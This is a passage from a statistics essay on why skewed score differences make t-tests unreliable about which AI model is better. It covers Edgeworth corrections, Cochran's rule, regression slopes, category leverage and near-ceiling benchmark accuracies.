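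If the evaluator could use the true standard deviation instead of the sample estimate, the imbalance would be smaller and reversed, with 1.1% of samples favouring B and 2.6% favouring A. Most of the t-test's imbalance therefore comes from estimating the standard deviation in its denominator.

Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation doesn't weaken as n grows. The t-statistic ends up twice as skewed as the mean, in the opposite direction.

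A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let X̄ be the sample mean, s the sample standard deviation, and μ, σ and γ the true mean, standard deviation and skewness of the values tested. Write Z = √n(X̄ − μ)/σ for the mean standardised with the true σ, and T = √n(X̄ − μ)/s for the t-statistic. When s is close to σ,

T ≈ Z × [1 − ½(s²/σ² − 1)].

The covariance between Z and s²/σ² is γ/√n, so the mean of T is about −γ/(2√n) instead of zero. The same dependence gives T a skewness of about −2γ/√n, compared with γ/√n for Z. When γ is positive, both the shift in T's mean and its negative skewness put more probability in its left tail.

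### The size of the error

An Edgeworth expansion corrects the normal curve for the shape of the data, using terms that shrink with powers of 1/√n. For the t-statistic, the first-order version is

P(T ≤ t) ≈ Φ(t) + γ(2t² + 1)φ(t)/(6√n).

Here t is any cutoff, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and n is the number of independent observations. The omitted terms shrink in proportion to 1/n.

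For the mean standardised with the true σ, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2021), in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*, give the corresponding formula:

P(Z ≤ t) ≈ Φ(t) − γ(t² − 1)φ(t)/(6√n).

At a cutoff of 1.96, the correction is 0.028γ/√n for the mean and 0.085γ/√n for the t-statistic. Skew therefore causes about three times as much error in a t-test as the distribution of the mean would suggest.

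Since t appears only as a square and φ is symmetric, the correction is the same at −1.96 and +1.96. The two tail probabilities are

P(T ≤ −1.96) ≈ 0.025 + 0.085γ/√n

P(T ≥ 1.96) ≈ 0.025 − 0.085γ/√n.

With n = 30 and γ = 1, the error in each tail is 0.085/5.48, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the left tail has a probability of about 4% and the right tail about 1%, instead of 2.5% each. Quadrupling the sample to 120 only halves the error, leaving tails of 3.3% and 1.7%. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of online experiments, reports that in Boos and Hughes-Oliver's simulations with several skewed distributions, the error in each tail was also roughly proportional to the skewness divided by √n.

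The sign of the skewness determines which model benefits. If the differences A − B have a long right tail, with a few large wins for A and many small wins for B, the t-test produces too many false findings that B is better. In a one-sample test of a strong model against a reference value, the long tail is on the left because failures are rare, so the test produces too many false findings that the model exceeds the reference.

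### Why the two-sided total can look right

Adding the two tail probabilities gives 5%, because the errors have equal size and opposite signs. The false positive rate of a two-sided test is therefore correct to first order, whatever the skewness. Hoglund (1991), in *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation*, calculates the error that remains. With cutoffs from the t-distribution, the two-sided false positive rate, in per cent, is approximately

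5 + (24.7γ² − 1.6κ)/n,

where κ is the kurtosis minus 3. For n = 30, γ = 1 and κ = 1.5, the values for one common skewed distribution (a gamma distribution), the total is 5.7%. A simulation that counted only the total would make the t-test look nearly sound, even though more than three quarters of the false findings would point in the same direction.

If the question is only whether two models differ, the total error rate is the right quantity, and 5.7% is close enough to 5% for most purposes. But model comparisons nearly always name a winner, so the error rate in each direction matters. Hesterberg argues that because researchers hardly ever report a significant difference without its direction, too few errors on one side do not make up for too many on the other. Gong and colleagues raise the same concern about online experiments, in which a company launches a new version only if it appears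 better.

The imbalance matters more when reporting is selective. If developers publish a comparison only when their own model wins, each developer's false positive rate comes from one tail. At n = 30 and γ = 1, that rate is about 4% for the developer of the model with many small wins and 1% for the developer of its rival. A one-sided test also has no second tail to offset the error. At the 5% level, its cutoff is about 1.645 and the error there is 0.110γ/√n, so with the same n and γ its actual false positive rate would be about 7% in one direction and 3% in the other.

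At a skewness of 1, these errors are still much smaller than the 28% false positive rate that came from counting repeated attempts as independent, so an evaluator with limited time should correct the sample count before dealing with skew.

### Sample size as a function of skewness

The tail formula requires n to be at least (0.0846γ/ε)² to keep the error in each tail below a chosen limit ε. The table gives the required n for three values of ε and for Cochran's rule, a looser standard that limits only the total error across both tails. The last column uses a skewness of 2, the value for the exponential distribution.

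| Standard for a two-sided 5% test | Required n | Largest skewness for which 30 is enough | Required n at skewness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tail between 2.25% and 2.75% | 1,144γ² | 0.16 | 4,578 |
| Each tail between 2% and 3% | 286γ² | 0.32 | 1,144 |
| Each tail between 1.5% and 3.5% | 72γ² | 0.65 | 286 |
| Total of at most 6% (Cochran's rule) | 25γ² | 1.10 | 100 |

Hesterberg uses the strictest of these standards, which requires each tail to be within a tenth of its intended 2.5%. Thirty observations then suffice only if the data are almost symmetric. To check the formula, Hesterberg simulated t intervals for exponential data, with 10,000 samples for most sample sizes. The tails met the standard at about n = 4,815, slightly above the predicted 4,578, and Hesterberg rounded this to 5,000. Methods that correct for skewness met the same standard with 101 or 220 observations.

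The required sample size depends on the skewness and the accuracy standard, so neither 30 nor 5,000 is a universal threshold. The figure of 5,000 applies to a skewness of 2 and a strict standard. Accepting tail probabilities between 2% and 3% reduces it to about 1,100. With a skewness of 0.5, the strict standard requires only 286 observations.

Real data can be more skewed than the exponential distribution. Hesterberg analysed 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon, most of them short and a few very long. A 95% t interval for the mean would lie entirely below the true value 3.5% of the time instead of the nominal 2.5%. By the first-order formula, that error implies a skewness of about 4.7. Hesterberg estimates that reducing the error to 0.25 percentage points, a tenth of the nominal rate, would take about 16 times as many observations.

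Draper and Guo (2021), in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*, calculate how large a sample must be before the normal curve accurately describes the distribution of its mean. Their population is another strongly skewed case, 842 American family incomes with a skewness of 5.07. They assume that σ is known, so their sample sizes are too small for a t-test. At the 1.96 cutoff, the normal approximation's error is 3.06 times as large for the t-statistic, so a t-test needs about 9.3 times the sample. The last column of the table applies this factor.

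| Largest error allowed in one tail | Mean with σ known (Draper and Guo) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 197 | 1,840 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 788 | 7,350 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 19,695 | 184,000 |

Draper and Guo calculated the sample sizes with a further correction that includes kurtosis. This raised the first figure from 197 to 213 and the others by smaller percentages, so skewness accounts for most of the requirement in this example. A t-test with their 197 observations would have a left-tail error rate of about 5.6%, more than twice what was intended.

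Stricter significance levels need larger samples. In a two-sided 1% test, each tail should contain 0.5%, and the error, using Hoglund's constant, is 0.034γ/√n. Keeping this error within a tenth of 0.5% requires about 4,700γ² observations, roughly four times as many as at the 5% level. This affects leaderboards in particular, because evaluators who test many pairs of models often lower the significance level to limit false findings.

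All these formulas use the skewness of the population, which evaluators usually have to estimate from the sample. Dalén (1983), in *How large must the sample size be?*, a study for Sweden's statistics agency, warns that this estimate may be badly biased in exactly the cases where the rule is needed. A sample of 30 may contain none of the rare values that make the population skewed. Even if it contains one, the skewness calculated from 30 observations cannot exceed 5.2. When the population is normal, skewness estimates from samples of 30 typically differ from zero by about 0.4, so thirty observations cannot show that the skewness is below 0.16, the level at which thirty would be enough under Hesterberg's standard.

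### The case for the t-test

Cochran's rule, the best-known defence of the t-test for skewed data, sets the minimum sample size at 25 times the squared skewness. Brewer found the rule in a textbook, and it comes from William Cochran's *Sampling Techniques*. Dalén explains that Cochran designed it so that a 95% confidence interval would miss the true value no more than 6% of the time. Hoglund's formula gives the same result, since at n = 25γ² its skewness term, 24.7γ²/n, adds almost exactly one percentage point to the expected 5%. *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling* (Sugden, Smith and Jones, 2000) also derives the rule from an Edgeworth expansion and extends it to means divided by an estimated standard error.

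Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, still present Cochran's rule as a guide for two-sided 95% intervals and investigate whether a variant works for proportions in stratified samples. But the rule controls only the combined error rate of the two tails. At n = 25γ², the ratio γ/√n is one fifth whatever the skewness, so the first-order error is 1.7 percentage points in each tail. A comparison that only just satisfies the rule therefore has tail error rates of about 4.2% and 0.8%, instead of 2.5% each.

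For exponential data, the two standards require very different sample sizes. Hoglund calculates that about 90 observations keep the total error rate within one percentage point of 5%, but keeping each tail within half a point of its nominal rate takes 1,144, and keeping it within a quarter of a point takes 1,144 × 2², or nearly 4,600. The same sample can therefore be large enough to test for any difference between two models but too small to test which one is better.

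Simulations support the t-test on the two-sided criterion. Dalén generated populations of 500 values from four families of skewed distributions, with six degrees of skewness in each. For each population, Dalén chose five sample sizes that should give coverage of at least 85%, 90%, 93%, 94% and 94.5%, then drew 1,000 samples of each size and calculated 95% t intervals. In 115 of the 120 combinations, coverage reached the expected level, often by a wide margin. The other five fell short by at most 0.4 percentage points, a shortfall that chance could easily produce with 1,000 samples.

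Dalén's sample sizes come from a variant of Cochran's rule that still works when the skewness is zero. Dalén replaces the skewness with the average absolute cubed distance from the mean, divided by σ³, which is at least 1 for any data. A sample size of about 20 times the square of this quantity should give 94% coverage. For normal data the variant is too strict, since it requires 51 observations where two are enough.

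A two-sample t-test, which compares models tested on separate sets of items, can remove the skewness problem. Gong and colleagues show that the skewness of the difference in means disappears if the two groups have the same size, spread and skewness, because the two long tails offset each other. If one group instead has 100 items and the other has 1,000, with scores of the same shape in both, their formula gives 86% of the tail error of a one-sample test on 100 items.

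Unequal group sizes can matter a lot, as Hesterberg's telephone data show. Regulators wanted to know whether Verizon repaired lines more slowly for its competitors' customers, and one comparison had 23 repairs for those customers against 1,664 for Verizon's own. A t-test that assumed equal variances gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0045, below the 1% threshold at which regulators counted a comparison against Verizon. A permutation test, which Hesterberg considers the correct method here, gave 0.0171, above the threshold.

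Pairing can offer similar protection against skew. If swapping the two models' scores on any item would not change their joint distribution, a difference of d is as likely as −d. The paired differences then have zero skewness, even if each model's own scores are very skewed. The ten-item example came close to this. Equal averages alone do not provide this protection, as the example of many small wins against a few large ones shows.

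These results support a limited version of the rule of thirty. A two-sided t-test on 30 values has close to the intended total false positive rate if the values come from independent items, are on a fine scale and have an absolute skewness below about 1. A conclusion about which model is better needs a larger sample or less skewed differences.

### Coarse scores and other limits of the expansion

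The first-order expansion can give impossible results. For a 1% test with n = 30 and γ = 1, it gives a right-tail probability of 0.5% − 0.63% = −0.13%. The result is negative because the omitted terms are too large to ignore. In such cases, the expansion still shows which tail is too heavy, but its numbers are unreliable.

The Berry–Esseen inequality guarantees a maximum error for the normal approximation at any sample size, but this limit is too loose to be useful at n = 30. Derumigny and colleagues apply it to a one-sided 5% test with σ known and a kurtosis of up to 9, the value for the exponential distribution. Until n exceeds 2,375, the limit is above 5 percentage points, so the inequality cannot rule out that the test almost never finds a difference. They derive tighter limits but leave the t-statistic, which uses an estimated standard deviation, for future research.

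Coarse scores cause a different problem because the expansion assumes that values vary smoothly, while right-or-wrong scores and whole-number grades can take only a few values. The mean of n such scores can also take only certain values, so the false positive rate changes in jumps as n grows. In the example with differences of −0.1 and +0.4, the test wrongly favours B 3.2% of the time with 32 items and 8.1% of the time with 33. The rate rises because samples with exactly three large wins for A now fall just beyond the cutoff.

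Dalén found that coverage can drop sharply at the textbook threshold of 30 observations. In a population of 300 values, 30 of them ones and the rest zeros, 95% t intervals covered the true proportion of 0.1 in 95.6% of samples with 29 observations but only 82.6% of samples with 30. Samples that contain exactly one 1 cause the drop. Their interval extends to 0.102 with 29 observations, which just includes 0.1, but only to 0.098 with 30. Dalén notes that Cochran did not intend the 25γ² rule for such data and recommended other criteria for proportions.

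The errors from coarse scores shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, as skewness errors do, but they need not cancel between the tails. According to Hoglund, keeping the two-sided total within one percentage point can require up to 34(h/σ)² observations, where h is the gap between neighbouring possible values. Hoglund derives this for cases where σ is known or depends only on the mean, as it does for right-or-wrong scores. In the example, h is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, so the requirement is about 213 items, compared with 56 under Cochran's rule. For scores recorded in steps of 0.01 with the same σ, the requirement is less than one item, so coarseness is not a concern.

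Draper and Guo show that an extra term for the gap between values can correct much of the error. They used roulette bets, which have only two outcomes and can be extremely skewed. For a bet on a single number, the expansion with this term closely matched the true probability of being ahead from about 15 spins onward. This calculation used the wheel's known odds, but an evaluator has to estimate the corresponding probabilities from the same few items that the test uses.

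## Regression t-tests with symmetric and skewed variables

Regression also produces t-statistics, but skewness affects them differently. A regression line relates one variable to another, such as a model's per-item scores to the number of reasoning steps each item needs. Its slope, β, is the expected change in score for each extra step, and the usual t-test checks whether β is zero. The test's reliability depends on the distributions of both the scores, y, and the regressor, x, which is the variable used to predict them. Skewness in one of them does little harm if the other is symmetric.

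In the ten-item example, model B failed three items. Suppose those three need 6, 5 and 5 steps, and the seven solved items need 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The estimated slope and its standard error are

β̂ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

SE = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The mean number of steps is 3.5, the numerator of the slope is −5.5 and its denominator is 22.5, so β̂ is −0.24. Each extra step lowers model B's estimated success rate by 24 percentage points. The residuals are the gaps between the actual scores and the line. Their squares add up to 0.76, and dividing by n − 2 = 8 and taking the square root gives s = 0.31. The standard error is 0.065 and the t-statistic is −3.8, which is beyond the cutoff of ±2.31 for eight degrees of freedom.

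The regressor can also be an indicator that is 1 for items in one group and 0 for all others. The slope is then the difference between the groups' mean scores, and its t-statistic equals that of a two-sample t-test with equal variances. So a regression can compare two models tested on separate items, or one model's scores on geometry items with its scores on all other items.

### A simulation with 11 distributions

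Randahl tested the rule of thirty on regressions with one regressor, using 6,534 combinations of 11 distributions for x, the same 11 for y and 54 sample sizes from 4 to 10,000. Because x and y were independent, the true slope was zero and the t-statistics should have followed the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For each combination, Randahl fitted 1,000 regressions and checked whether their t-statistics followed that distribution with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. Randahl repeated this 500 times per combination and recorded how often the test rejected the t-distribution at the 5% level. A rejection rate near 5% counted as convergence.

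| Distribution | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 3.0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 1.8 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 0 | 6.0 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) (most values near 0 or 1) | 0 | 1.1 |
| Beta(5, 2) | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| Beta(5, 1) | −1.2 | 4.2 |
| Beta(5, 0.5) | −1.9 | 7.3 |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 6.2 | 114 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 33 | 10,078 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 414 | 9.2 million |

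Beta(5, 0.5) looks most like graded scores near a ceiling. Its values lie between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.91, about a quarter of them are above 0.99, and only 1% are below 0.5. It is still a mild case, because right-or-wrong scores are equally skewed at an accuracy of about 85% and reach a skewness of −4.1 at 95%. Real graded scores also tend to cluster at exactly the maximum, which a Beta distribution cannot reproduce.

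When both variables were symmetric, the t-statistics converged at n = 4, the smallest size tried, except that combinations with Beta(0.1, 0.1) needed n = 8. They also converged at n = 4 when only one variable was symmetric, unless the other was at least as skewed as a log-normal distribution with σ = 1. The t-statistics for near-ceiling scores like Beta(5, 0.5) therefore converged at n = 4 when the regressor was symmetric. When both variables were log-normal with σ of at least 1, the t-statistics had not converged by n = 10,000.

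Convergence here means that the test detected no departure in a sample of 1,000 t-statistics. With 1,000 values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Randahl ran as a robustness check, rejects only if the two cumulative distributions differ by at least about 4 percentage points at some point. The Anderson–Darling test is more sensitive in the tails but can still miss small errors there.

Randahl therefore also measured the false positive rate directly and found that it was usually close to 5%. In the worst case, with both variables log-normal and σ = 2, it was about 6% at n = 30. With a light-tailed distribution such as the uniform, the rate tended to be below 5%, which makes the test cautious. Adding a second regressor made no substantial difference, whatever its distribution. Randahl concludes that the rule of thirty holds for most combinations, but is stricter than necessary when either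 variable is symmetric and too lax when the variables are highly skewed. Randahl adds that small samples still have little power.

These false positive rates are two-sided, so too many errors in one tail can be offset by too few in the other, as in one-sample tests. In the worst case, nearly all of the 6% must be false findings of a positive slope. With 30 items, the largest x and the largest y fall on the same item in one of every 30 samples, and that item alone can then produce a strong positive correlation. No single item can produce an equally strong negative correlation, because neither variable has extreme low values.

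### Why one symmetric variable is enough

In a regression with one regressor, the t-statistic for a zero slope depends only on n and the correlation r between x and y:

T = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

The correlation is symmetric in x and y, so swapping them leaves T unchanged. If x and y are independent, any property of y's distribution that makes the test reliable also makes it reliable when x's distribution has that property instead.

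If either variable is symmetric around its mean, positive and negative values of T are equally likely at every sample size, however skewed the other variable is. Suppose y is symmetric. Reflecting every y around y's mean gives a sample that was just as likely, and it reverses the sign of r without changing its size. The same argument works for x. The two tail probabilities are therefore equal, but they may not be 2.5% each.

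When neither variable is symmetric, the size of the imbalance depends on how the slope weights the errors. An error, ε, is the gap between a score and the true line. If the true slope is zero, the estimated slope is

β̂ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)εᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

so each error has a weight proportional to xᵢ − x̄. The skewness of a weighted sum of independent errors is their own skewness, γ_ε, times Σwᵢ³/(Σwᵢ²)^(3/2), where the wᵢ are the weights. For these weights, that factor is the skewness of the regressor, γ_x, divided by √n. The skewness of the slope is therefore

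γ_x γ_ε / √n.

The correlation between an estimate and its estimated standard deviation, which does most of the damage in a one-sample test, vanishes to first order for a slope, because the weights xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero. Hall (1989), in *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in Regression Problems*, shows that the slope therefore has the same first-order expansion whether σ is known or estimated:

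P(T ≤ t) ≈ Φ(t) − γ_x γ_ε (t² − 1)φ(t)/(6√n).

At a cutoff of 1.96, the tail probabilities are

P(T ≤ −1.96) ≈ 0.025 − 0.028γ_x γ_ε/√n

P(T ≥ 1.96) ≈ 0.025 + 0.028γ_x γ_ε/√n.

The constant is a third of the 0.085 for a one-sample t-test. Keeping each tail between 2% and 3% requires about 31(γ_x γ_ε)² observations, compared with 286γ² for a one-sample test. Thirty observations meet this standard if the product of the two skewnesses is no larger than about 1. Many ordinary regressions satisfy that condition, which helps explain why Randahl found that the rule is often adequate.

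If x and y both follow Beta(5, 0.5), the product of their skewnesses is about 3.7, and at n = 30 the tails contain roughly 0.6% and 4.4%, so the total is still about 5%. With two log-normal variables and σ = 1, the product is 38, and keeping each tail between 2% and 3% would take about 45,000 observations, which is consistent with 10,000 being too few in the simulation. For σ = 2, the expansion is not useful at these sample sizes, because the population skewness is 414 but the skewness of a sample of 10,000 cannot exceed 100, and a few extreme values dominate the result.

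Hall's next term gives the two-sided false positive rate. With cutoffs from the t-distribution, it is approximately, in per cent,

5 + (0.80κ_x κ_ε − 2.75γ_x²γ_ε²)/n,

where κ_x and κ_ε are the kurtoses of the regressor and the errors, each minus 3. A light-tailed regressor has a negative κ_x, which lowers the rate when the errors are heavy-tailed, in line with Randahl's results. These effects are small for moderate distributions. A uniform regressor with Laplace errors gives a rate of 4.9% at n = 30, and two Laplace variables give 5.2%.

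### Earlier theory and exact results

Statisticians had known about the role of the regressor for decades before Randahl, who presents it as contrary to theory, since textbooks usually discuss only whether the errors are normal. Xia, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is the regression F-test doubly robust?*, quote Box and Watson's 1962 conclusion that a regression test's sensitivity to non-normal scores depends on how non-normal the regressors are. Box and Watson derived a correction factor by studying how the test statistic varies when the errors are randomly reassigned to the observations.

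They used two sets of regressors to show that the same regression formula can give a reliable test or an unreliable one. In the first set, indicators divide the observations into groups, and the test compares the group means. This test is robust when the groups have similar sizes. In the second set, each of the first few observations has its own indicator, and the rest have only zeros. The formula then compares the average squared value of the first few observations with that of the rest. This amounts to a test for equal variances, which is notoriously sensitive to non-normality.

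Xia and colleagues prove that the F-statistic follows its textbook distribution exactly if the regressors and errors are independent and either of them is rotationally invariant. The F-test can test several coefficients at once, and it is equivalent to the two-sided t-test when it tests only one. The n errors can be treated as the coordinates of one point in n-dimensional space. They are rotationally invariant if rotating the space around the origin leaves the point's distribution unchanged, as happens with independent normal errors of equal variance.

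The proof is simplest with one regressor. After subtracting the means, the correlation between the x values and the errors is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If one vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the angle has the same distribution whatever the direction of the other vector. A regressor with independent, normally distributed values therefore makes the t-test exact even for right-or-wrong scores at 99% accuracy, as long as the regressor and the scores are independent.

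Randahl reports that the false positive rate had not reached 5% in some simulated cases with one normal variable and one log-normal variable with σ = 1. But this theorem implies that the rate in such cases is exactly 5% at every sample size when draws are independent, so the deviation must come from simulation noise or from the way the simulation was run.

Symmetry is weaker than rotational invariance. Uniform, Laplace and balanced indicator variables are all symmetric, but none of them makes the test exact. Xia and colleagues mainly analyze how inaccurate the test can become when invariance fails. They split the squared length of the error vector into the shares explained by the tested regressors, explained by the other regressors, and left unexplained. They then use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of these shares is from the one that makes the test exact. This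 distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

For a t-test, the error in the false positive rate is at most about 2.5 times the cube root of this distance (after multiplying the shares by n). Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point would therefore require a distance below one ten-millionth. Xia and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of this limit, so no general guarantee can use a better power than the cube root. If only the tail beyond the cutoff matters, the error generally grows with the square root of the distance, which gives a tighter limit for small distances.

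An evaluator cannot easily measure the distance, so the result works as a warning but not as a practical check. The worst cases are also artificial, and they require only that the order of the observations does not matter, which is weaker than independence. Most benchmarks with independent items probably do much better than the bound, but calling a regressor "nearly normal" does not prove it.

### Equal groups and rare categories

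Skewness cancels in a two-sample t-test with equal groups because the model indicator has as many ones as zeros. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the tails of the t-statistic are equal, even near the ceiling. Randomly assigning 500 items to each model makes the groups equal by design.

By contrast, the skewness of a category indicator grows without limit as the category's share of the items approaches zero, because it follows the formula for right-or-wrong scores with that share in place of the accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them on geometry, and a model solves 95% of both geometry and other items. The skewness is 4.1 for the indicator and −4.1 for the scores, so their product is −17. Dividing by √1,000 gives −0.54, and the first-order error is 1.5 percentage points in each tail. The test should falsely show geometry to be harder in 4.0% of cases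 and easier in 1.0%.

Hall derived the expansion for errors with a smooth distribution, which right-or-wrong scores don't have, so the figures should be checked against binomial probabilities. These are about 3.8% for "harder" and 0.01% for "easier". The model should fail 2.5 geometry items on average, and six failures are usually enough for the test to find that geometry is harder. But even if the model solves all 50 geometry items, the test finds that geometry is easier only if the model fails at least 69 of the other 950 items, when about 48 failures are expected. The test has almost no chance of finding that the category is easier with 1,000 items, even though that is more than 30 times the sample size required by the rule of thirty.

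One way to describe the problem is leverage, which measures how much influence an observation's own score has on the fitted line at that point. With one regressor, the leverage of item i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

For an indicator, this simplifies to one divided by the number of items in the same group. Each geometry item has a leverage of 1/50, and each of the others 1/950. Xia and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Peter Huber that regression estimates approach a normal distribution if the largest leverage shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Adding more algebra items does not meet this condition, because the leverage of the geometry items stays at 1/50.

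Boik (2006), in *Accurate confidence intervals in regression analyses of non-normal data*, turns the same idea into an effective sample size, which is the sum of the squared weights on the errors divided by the largest squared weight. It equals n for a mean and nf/(1 − f) for a category with a share f of up to one half of the items. The table applies this to a benchmark of 1,000 items and a model with 95% accuracy. The last column gives the total number of items needed to keep each tail between 2% and 3%, according to the first-order formula.

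| Share of items in the category | Skewness of the indicator | Effective sample size at n = 1,000 | Total items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1,000 | No minimum from skewness |
| 20% | 1.5 | 250 | 1,180 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 111 | 3,720 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 53 | 8,910 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 10 | 50,700 |

The geometry comparison has an effective sample size of 53, so it would pass the n ≥ 30 rule even if n counted effective observations. The rule would still be too lax because the scores are so skewed. The "no minimum" in the top row also doesn't mean that very small samples are safe. With 15 items per model and 95% accuracy, the two tails are equal, but the t-test reports a difference only about 0.5% of the time when there is none, because the models rarely produce enough failures to reach the cutoff.

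Effective sample size depends on the question as well as the data, so one value of n cannot describe every test on the same dataset. In Boik's example, a regression on 12 rock samples with three regressors has an effective sample size of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.9 for the three slopes, but 9.4 for one particular combination of the coefficients. Similarly, an evaluator could have plenty of items for comparing two models overall but far too few for comparing them in one category.

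The skewness formula also explains the gap between the t-test and the permutation test in Hesterberg's telephone data. The indicator variable marking the 23 repairs for competitors' customers has a skewness of 8.4. Applying the formula with this value and the skewness of the repair times raises the t-test's one-sided p-value from 0.0045 to about 0.017, almost exactly the permutation test's result.

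With several regressors, the relevant skewness is that of the part of x that the other regressors cannot predict. Randahl's extra regressor made little difference, but one related to x could matter. For example, two models might attempt equal numbers of items overall, but one receives most of the geometry items and the other most of the algebra items. The model indicator may then no longer be balanced after the regression adjusts for category.

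### Why a paired test loses this protection

Most benchmark comparisons give both models the same items. A paired t-test on the score differences is a regression with only an intercept, dᵢ = α + εᵢ, and it tests whether α is zero. The estimate of α gives every error the same positive weight, so the weights do not sum to zero, and there is no regressor whose symmetry could offset the skewness of the differences.

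Hall shows that the slope's favourable properties do not extend to the intercept or to the predicted mean at a given value of x. At the average value of x, Hall's expansion reduces to the one-sample version, with its larger constant of 0.085. Adding a balanced regressor, such as item length, to a model of the paired differences would not help an evaluator, because the average gap between the models would still depend on the intercept. The new slope would show whether that gap changes with length.

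The effect can be large in a small sample. In Boik's rock data, correcting for skewness moves the ordinary one-sided 5% cutoffs for one predicted mean from ±1.86 to −2.36 and +1.58, although the estimated skewness of the errors is only 0.9.

Putting both models' scores in one column and adding a balanced model indicator does not reliably recover the protection against skewness. The two scores on each item are related, so treating them as independent observations would be wrong. Adding a separate indicator for each item removes the shared difficulty and gives exactly the paired t-statistic. The balanced model indicator then protects against skewness only if both models' errors are independent and have the same distribution, which already makes the paired differences symmetric.

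Xia and colleagues quote a 2021 survey that called the t-test insensitive to non-normality, and they would limit this claim to the one-sample test. The limited claim is compatible with the results for intercepts because the two concern different errors. A one-sample test gives every observation a leverage of 1/n, the lowest possible, so no single item has excessive weight. That helps keep the total false positive rate close to 5%, but it does not make false positives equally common in the two tails.

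### When the errors depend on the model

In Randahl's simulation, the distribution of y was the same at every value of x. Near a ceiling, the distribution often changes with x. A right-or-wrong score with accuracy p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.0099 at 99%, so if two models near the ceiling differ in accuracy, their errors also differ in spread and skewness.

For right-or-wrong scores from independent items, the assumption holds if the two models have equal accuracy, because accuracy determines the whole distribution. The test of no difference is then unaffected, but a confidence interval for the difference is affected when the accuracies differ. With graded scores, two models can have equal averages but different distributions, so even the test of no difference may rely on a false assumption.

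Suppose a new model with a true accuracy of 90% attempts 50 items, and an older one with 99% accuracy attempts 950 others. Ordinary regression estimates a single error variance for both groups, and the older model's many items mostly determine it. The resulting standard error for the gap is about 1.7 percentage points, but it should be about 4.3. A 95% interval would contain the true gap only a little more than half the time. If the two accuracies were swapped, the standard error would be about two and a half times too large. With equal numbers of items, the formula gives the right standard error in both cases, which is another reason to prefer balanced groups.

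Estimating a separate variance for each group corrects the standard error but makes the test more sensitive to skewness. The estimated standard error then depends largely on the smaller group and is again correlated with that group's mean. For groups of 100 and 1,000 items with the same score distribution, the first-order error in each tail is 0.24γ percentage points with a single variance and 0.73γ with separate variances, where γ is the skewness of the scores. The errors have opposite signs, so the two versions of the t-test tend to be biased towards different models.

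## Comparing separately reported accuracies near 100% or 0%

AI companies often publish only a model's overall accuracy on each benchmark, so readers have no per-item scores to analyse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

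GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA, so these models missed only about 8 to 15 each. Astra scored 96.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.6%, a gap of about three questions. With only the two accuracies, p̂_A and p̂_B, the usual standard error of the gap is

√(p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)/n_B).

Here the standard error of the difference is 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval for Astra's lead runs from −2.8 to 5.6 points. Even the gap between the best and worst of the six models is 1.5 standard errors.

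This calculation is rough. It assumes one attempt per question, but 94.6% of 198 questions is 187.3, not a whole number, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts. It also assumes the models answered separate sets of questions, which usually makes the interval too wide if they answered the same ones. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. The highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the model's true accuracy, and a standard error doesn't correct for that.

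### How skewness grows towards the ceiling

As noted earlier, a right-or-wrong score with accuracy p has a skewness of

(1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

The table shows how this affects the standard 95% (Wald) interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The coverage figures come from exact binomial probabilities.

| True accuracy | Skewness | Expected failures in 30 items | Chance of no failures in 30 | Coverage, 30 items | Coverage, 100 items |
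|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15 | under 0.1% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| 80% | −1.5 | 6 | 0.1% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| 95% | −4.1 | 1.5 | 21% | 78.2% | 87.7% |
| 98% | −6.9 | 0.6 | 55% | 45.4% | 86.6% |

Thirty items are enough at an accuracy of 50% or 80%, but at 98% the interval misses the true value more than half the time. Most of the misses come from perfect scores, where p̂(1 − p̂) = 0 and the interval therefore has no width.

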